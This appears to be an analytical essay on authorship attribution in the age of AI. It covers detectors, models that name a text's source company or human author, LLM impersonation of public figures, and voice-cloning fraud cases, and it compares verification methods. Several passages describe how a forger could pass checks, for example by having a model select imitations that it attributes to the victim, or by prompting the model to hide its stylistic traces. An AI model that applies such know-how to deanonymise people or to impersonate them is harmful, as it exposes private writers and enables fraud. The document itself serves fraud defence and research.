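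Druckenmiller disclosed his use of AI only when asked. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, notes that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI, either when it published the article or after he confirmed using it. A reader could reasonably object to that, but the article was not a forgery, because Druckenmiller had approved it and held the views in it. In Grant's terms, a machine put many of the words together and Druckenmiller signed them off.

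Newspapers disagree about whether this is acceptable. *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (Peck, 2026) contrasts the case with a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann in the Financial Times the same month. The newspaper added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft, which its code prohibits. It objected to how Hausmann had written the column and did not suggest that someone else was behind it.

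Desai and colleagues similarly distinguish between who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 99% of the time when a person had supplied them and a machine had written the prose. It was right about the prose in only 81% of these cases, partly because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as machine prose, including texts in which the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. But a verdict of "human ideas" would not have shown that the ideas were Druckenmiller's.

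When honest customers use chatbots, a detector's flag becomes weaker evidence of forgery, as does a rejection by an authorship test. If forgers use fine-tuned models, a flag could even be evidence that a letter is genuine. Suppose a bank's customers put half of their genuine letters through an ordinary chatbot, and a detector flags 97% of such text but only 3% of letters from forgers' fine-tuned models. It would flag 48.5% of the genuine letters, so a flag would be about 16 times as likely on a genuine letter as on a forged one.

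### Naming the company

Detectors can also try to identify which model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of options. The table gives the share of texts for which each of the five named the right company or the exact model.

| Model making the judgement | Right company: all 11 | Right company: Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Right company: the other eight | Exact model |
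|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60% | 99.8% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 98% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45% | 98% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 59% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11% | 29% | 0.1% | 0% |

The strongest models almost always recognized texts by the three leading companies' models, but they often attributed texts by other companies' models to one of those three. The three best models each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this fits reports that some companies have trained their models on Claude's output. An answer of "Claude" is therefore less certain than the 98% suggests.

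Some of the clues were typing conventions, which a forger could easily change. The judges associated GPT with curly quotation marks, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight ones, and Claude with spaces around dashes. The models also wrote in their own default styles, so accuracy might be lower for a text in a named person's style. Identifying the company whose model wrote a fraudulent email would not identify the person who typed the prompt.

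### Naming the person

Desai and colleagues then asked models to name the human author of a single text. The models had no samples of the person's writing, no list of candidates and no access to the web, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training.

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 researchers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One member of the team had helped run the conference and did this part of the analysis alone. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5%. When the researchers gave Fable the public list of 3,672 reviewers for a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off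 the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

People find a similar task much harder. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that when researchers and models had to pick a paper's author from a few candidates, the researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

On Reddit, Fable named the username behind 31% of 1,258 recent comments. It named 69% of people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, 13% of those who had posted up to 50 times and 2% of those who had not posted. It named every fiction writer whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the website Goodreads, but identified the author of only 4% of the stories by writers without a profile there.

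These differences probably depend on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Nobody outside the companies can inspect that data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. So a prolific forum user or a well-known academic is easy to identify, while a bank customer who has published nothing is probably safe.

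Much of the evidence came from content rather than style. Fable identified one reviewer for a *Nature* journal partly because he described himself as a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist view of how income affects happiness. It named the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. In a smaller test with 34 papers, Opus named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Topic control is meant to remove this kind of evidence, but someone trying to unmask an anonymous writer has no reason to exclude it.

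Style also contributed something to the models' accuracy. When Gemini 4 Argon rewrote texts to hide the author's style but keep the meaning, Opus's accuracy on Reddit fell from 17% to 10%. On reviews that members of the research team and two students had written, accuracy for the two models tested fell from about 41% to 15%. Rewriting made much less difference for stories and research papers. It may also have blurred some details of content, so the drops in accuracy may not be due to style alone.

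### Naming an author and catching an imitator

A bank or a newspaper might hope to use such a model to check who sent a message. If a message is presented as the work of a well-known economist, and Fable names that economist without prompting, the message seems more likely to be genuine. When Fable gave its confidence as 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence.

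Those figures come from people writing as themselves. The prompt was to name the human who wrote the text, which assumes that the text was not an imitation. The method also works badly for honest people who use AI. Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 signed peer reviews as machine-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those 770. A review written by a chatbot and signed by the reviewer who used it would therefore usually fail the check, just as a forgery might.

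Desai and colleagues ran one small test of imitation. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums where they posted, but no writing samples, and asked it to write two comments in the style of each account. Then they asked Opus who had written the comments.

| Reddit accounts | Opus named the imitated user from at least one comment |
|---|---|
| Familiar to Opus, and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
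| Familiar, but not identified from real comments | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not familiar, but identified from real comments | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

The people whose real writing Opus recognises best are also the ones it imitates best, but Opus itself judged the imitated comments. It may have recognised its own version of each person, including the subjects that person usually discusses. Another model or a friend might not have been fooled. The test also did not measure whether a machine-text detector would have flagged the comments.

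The result is still discouraging for checking identity. A forger could imitate one of those 166 users by having Opus write two comments and posting whichever one Opus attributes to the victim. Even if Opus always recognised the user's real comments, a match would be only about twice as likely for a real comment as for a forged one (100% against 45%).

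## When a model speaks as a named person

A forger can also use software to speak a model's words in a copy of the named person's voice. Aggazzotti and Smith point out that voice recognition is then unreliable. That leaves only the words to judge, and there are usually few of them.

Some voice-cloning software reads out a typed script, which a language model may have written. Other software changes the sound of a fraudster's voice during the call, so the words are the fraudster's own. A word-frequency test could therefore be measuring either a machine's imitation or a person's, and whoever answers the phone has no easy way to tell which.

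### Calls and voicemails in 2025 and 2026

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under a name that looked like the official email address of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor was probably using AI-generated text and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts.

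According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the impostor usually chats briefly about a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. The warning's sample first message does little more than propose a Signal call and give a number, so a word-frequency test has almost nothing to count.

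A more expensive case began in February 2026, when Paolo Molesini, the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Then someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm phoned to confirm the request. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. The fraudsters took €95 million, of which about €36 million is still missing.

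It is not clear whether a person or a language model chose the caller's words. Either way, a word-frequency test would have needed transcripts of the lawyer's real phone calls, which Molesini probably did not have.

### Answering for politicians on television

*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) tested how convincing a model's words are without the voice. The final dataset had 520 answers by 112 speakers, taken from transcripts of *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians, journalists and other public figures answer questions from an audience. For each answer, GPT-4 Turbo received the question and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and was told to reply as that person in a conversational tone and about 200 words.

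The researchers then recruited 948 British adults, each of whom judged eight answers on five-point scales. The participants believed that all the answers came from the programme. Some saw one answer at a time, and others saw the real answer and the imitation side by side.

Participants who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was 0.66 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen imitation would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen real answer roughly two-thirds of the time. When the answers appeared side by side, the difference shrank to 0.22 standard deviations but still favoured the imitations.

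The authenticity ratings do not show that GPT-4 Turbo had captured how each person talks. The prompt contained none of the speaker's own words, although the model had probably seen some of them in training. Participants also rated the imitations about 1.2 standard deviations higher on both coherence and relevance, which may have raised the authenticity ratings. The real speakers were answering live on national television, so they had less chance to be coherent.

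The participants paid some attention to who was supposed to be speaking. When the researchers attributed a real answer to a different public figure, its authenticity rating fell by 0.46 standard deviations. But being familiar with the speaker didn't seem to help much. Participants who were at least fairly familiar with the person gave ratings with almost the same distribution as the full group's, though there were too few of them to show significant differences.

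The imitations often expressed different views from the real answers. Participants judged about half the pairs to be dissimilar in content and about a third to be similar, and similarity was almost unrelated to perceived authenticity. A fraudster or propagandist could therefore attribute a new opinion to a politician without making the answer noticeably less believable.

Simple counts distinguished the real answers from the imitations much better than the participants did. The real speakers used far more phrases such as "I think" (a gap of 1.05 standard deviations). The imitations had a more varied vocabulary (1.67) and repeated more words from the question (1.81). An existing machine-text detector classified 89% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

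These differences are signs of GPT-4 Turbo, but they do not rule out a particular politician as the source of the answer. A forger could also remove some of them by asking the model to hedge more and stop repeating the question.

### Five people and fifteen imitations

Tripto, Uchendu and colleagues (2023), in *HANSEN*, ran authorship tests on machine-written speech instead of asking people to judge it. Their benchmark combines 17 collections of human speech, including TED talks, podcasts and arguments before the US Supreme Court, with more than 20,000 texts by ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Vicuna. The prompts gave details of the speaker and the occasion. One called for an interview with the tennis player Roger Federer, using the reporter's actual questions. When asked about the Williams sisters' rivalry, Federer had begun "I don't know. I'd say", but all three models began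 with praise.

The researchers first trained a program on short sequences of characters and had it choose among 20 human speakers. They then replaced 15 of the humans with imitations of the other five, one of each person by each model. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses a speaker's texts or credits the speaker with someone else's.

| Collection | 20 people | 5 people and 15 imitations |
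|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Speeches by US financial regulators | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Tennis interviews | 0.95 | 0.42 |

Tripto and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models can impersonate human speakers. But the same drop could occur even if the program never mistook an imitation for a real person. Suppose it always identified the real speakers and recognised which model had produced each imitation, but could only guess which of the five people the model was imitating. It would score 1 on the five people and about 0.2 on the 15 imitations, an average of (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.2) / 20, or 0.4. The actual scores on TED talks and tennis interviews were 0.37 and 0.42.

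Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they treated each model as a single speaker alongside seven people, the same program scored 0.89 on TED talks and 0.83 on tennis interviews. So it could usually tell the models from the people, and many of its errors with the 20 labels probably came from confusing one model's Federer with the same model's version of another player. To measure how well the models impersonate Federer, the researchers would need to count how often the program attributed an imitation of him to Federer himself.

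### What a fair comparison needs

The known sample should be speech, and ideally the same kind of speech. In the 1990s, Sanford and colleagues found that people's word habits change between speaking and writing, and Tripto and colleagues later measured how this affects a modern test. They trained the character program on people's writing and then had it identify the same people's speech from among ten candidates. The program scored 0.45 for students, compared with a perfect 1 when both samples were speech. For officials at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it scored 0.58, compared with about 0.9.

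The students used about three times as many first-person words in speech as in writing (28.7 against 9.8 on the paper's count), while the officials used only slightly more (8.1 against 7.0). The officials' difference is probably smaller because their speeches are scripted and reviewed, which makes them resemble written statements. The commission prepares speeches this way because a careless phrase could move markets.

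Someone other than the speaker may also have written the script. A tester who compared a voicemail in Rubio's voice with his published speeches would partly be comparing it with his speechwriters' prose. A genuine voicemail might therefore fail the test, while a forged one might pass, since the speeches are easy to find and a forger could give them to a model as samples. Unscripted answers at press conferences would be a better sample, though officials often prepare those too.

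Both recordings also need the same transcription rules. The transcripts in HANSEN come from official websites, human transcribers and automatic speech recognition, which can treat hesitations differently. Suppose a man says "um" 15 times in every thousand words. If a person transcribes his old calls and keeps every "um", but his phone's software deletes them from the disputed voicemail, the test will find a difference that has nothing to do with who spoke. One transcriber should prepare both samples, preferably without knowing which is in dispute.

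The comparison also needs several other speakers who might say the same things. For the Fideuram call, those would be other lawyers discussing transactions with clients. Their calls would indicate whether a phrase that seems typical of one partner is just how lawyers talk. The other person on the line also influences how someone talks. On two collections of American talk shows, the character program scored only 0.52 and 0.58 with ten speakers, and Tripto and colleagues suggest that guests adapt to the host's style.

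The tester should include machine imitations of the named person and of the other speakers, to check whether the test is only detecting the model.

The error rates must be measured on samples as short as the disputed message, since a test that works on a ten-minute call may fail on an 80-word voicemail. Gupta and Ishihara tested six recent models, but on written reviews of about 700 words. Herbold et al. and Tripto et al. studied speech, but mostly by public figures and with models that are now several generations old. None of these studies measured how often a word-frequency test accepts a short spoken imitation of a private person as genuine.

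### What a pass is worth

Suppose, using invented error rates, that a test accepts 90% of genuine voice messages and 20% of imitations. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 90/20, or 4.5, in favour of the named person. Rejection has a ratio of 10/80, or 1/8, which favours imitation.

If 50 of 100 messages are genuine, the test accepts 45 of them and 10 of the 50 imitations, so 45 of the 55 accepted messages, or 82%, are genuine. If only 10 of the 100 are genuine, the test accepts 9 of them and 18 of the 90 imitations, so only 9 of the 27 accepted messages, or 33%, are genuine.

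| Share of messages that are genuine | Genuine, if the test accepts | Genuine, if the test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 1.4% |

The test is the same in every row, so the conclusion depends heavily on the kind of message. Nearly all voicemails in a colleague's name asking to move a lunch are genuine, so even one that the test rejects is probably genuine. A first message in a cabinet member's name, sent from a new account and asking to continue on another app, belongs nearer the bottom row or below it.

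For some calls, the prior odds that the caller is the named person are so low that no word-frequency test could make much difference. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counts nearly 61,000 complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The scammers mostly telephoned, and most often threatened victims with arrest unless they paid. The complaints cover impersonation in general, not just cloned voices. Many victims would never have heard the official speak, so they would have no sample of the official's speech to compare with the call.

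The 20% figure would also rise if the forger could run the test and send the best of several versions. With five independent versions, it would be 67%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 4.5 to 1.3, and at even prior odds an accepted message would be genuine 57% of the time.

### Calling back

The recipient could instead hang up and call the person back on a number they already had. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a call-back confirms 95% of genuine messages and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones, perhaps because the fraudster has taken over the phone line. The likelihood ratio is 95. If one message in ten is genuine, a confirmed message is genuine 91% of the time, compared with 33% for one that passed the word-frequency test. If half of all messages are genuine, a confirmed one is genuine 99% of the time.

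Three independent tests as good as the word-frequency test would together be about as strong as a call to a known phone number, since 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 is about 91. But three tests on the same 80 words would not be independent. A better language model could also raise the share of imitations that pass above 20%, though it would not change who answers the phone.

It matters who places the call and where the number comes from. Molesini received a phone call confirming the request, but it came from the same fraudsters as the WhatsApp message, so it added no independent evidence. Calling Intesa's chief executive on his usual number would probably have exposed the fraud. An incoming call that shows the right number isn't enough either, because scammers can fake the number displayed. The FBI has advised people since May 2025 to find the person's number independently and call it. The Canadian Anti-Fraud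 Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) likewise recommends using channels that the recipient has already confirmed.

Both agencies also give weaker advice, which is to listen for signs of a fake. The FBI mentions "tone and word choice" but concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The Canadian advisory mentions choppy sentences. In the experiment by Herbold and colleagues, the real speakers were less coherent than the imitations, so a listener who distrusted choppy speech might reject the genuine person.

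The FBI's suggestion that families agree on a secret word is better, because it tests what the caller knows instead of how the caller talks. A model that had read every message a grandson posted could imitate his phrasing, but it could not work out a word he had only said in person. The word is useful only until a fraudster hears it, so a family would need a new one after anyone gave it to a stranger on a call.

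A call-back works less well when the named person has a reason to lie. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, reports an FBI warning about cloned voices of candidates before the 2026 midterm elections. A candidate would truthfully deny having made such a recording, but might also deny a real one that was embarrassing. A reporter would then have to rely on other evidence, such as where the recording came from and who else was in the room. A word-frequency test could add to that evidence if the recording ran to several thousand words and the candidate had given many unscripted interviews for comparison, but thirty seconds of audio would be too short.
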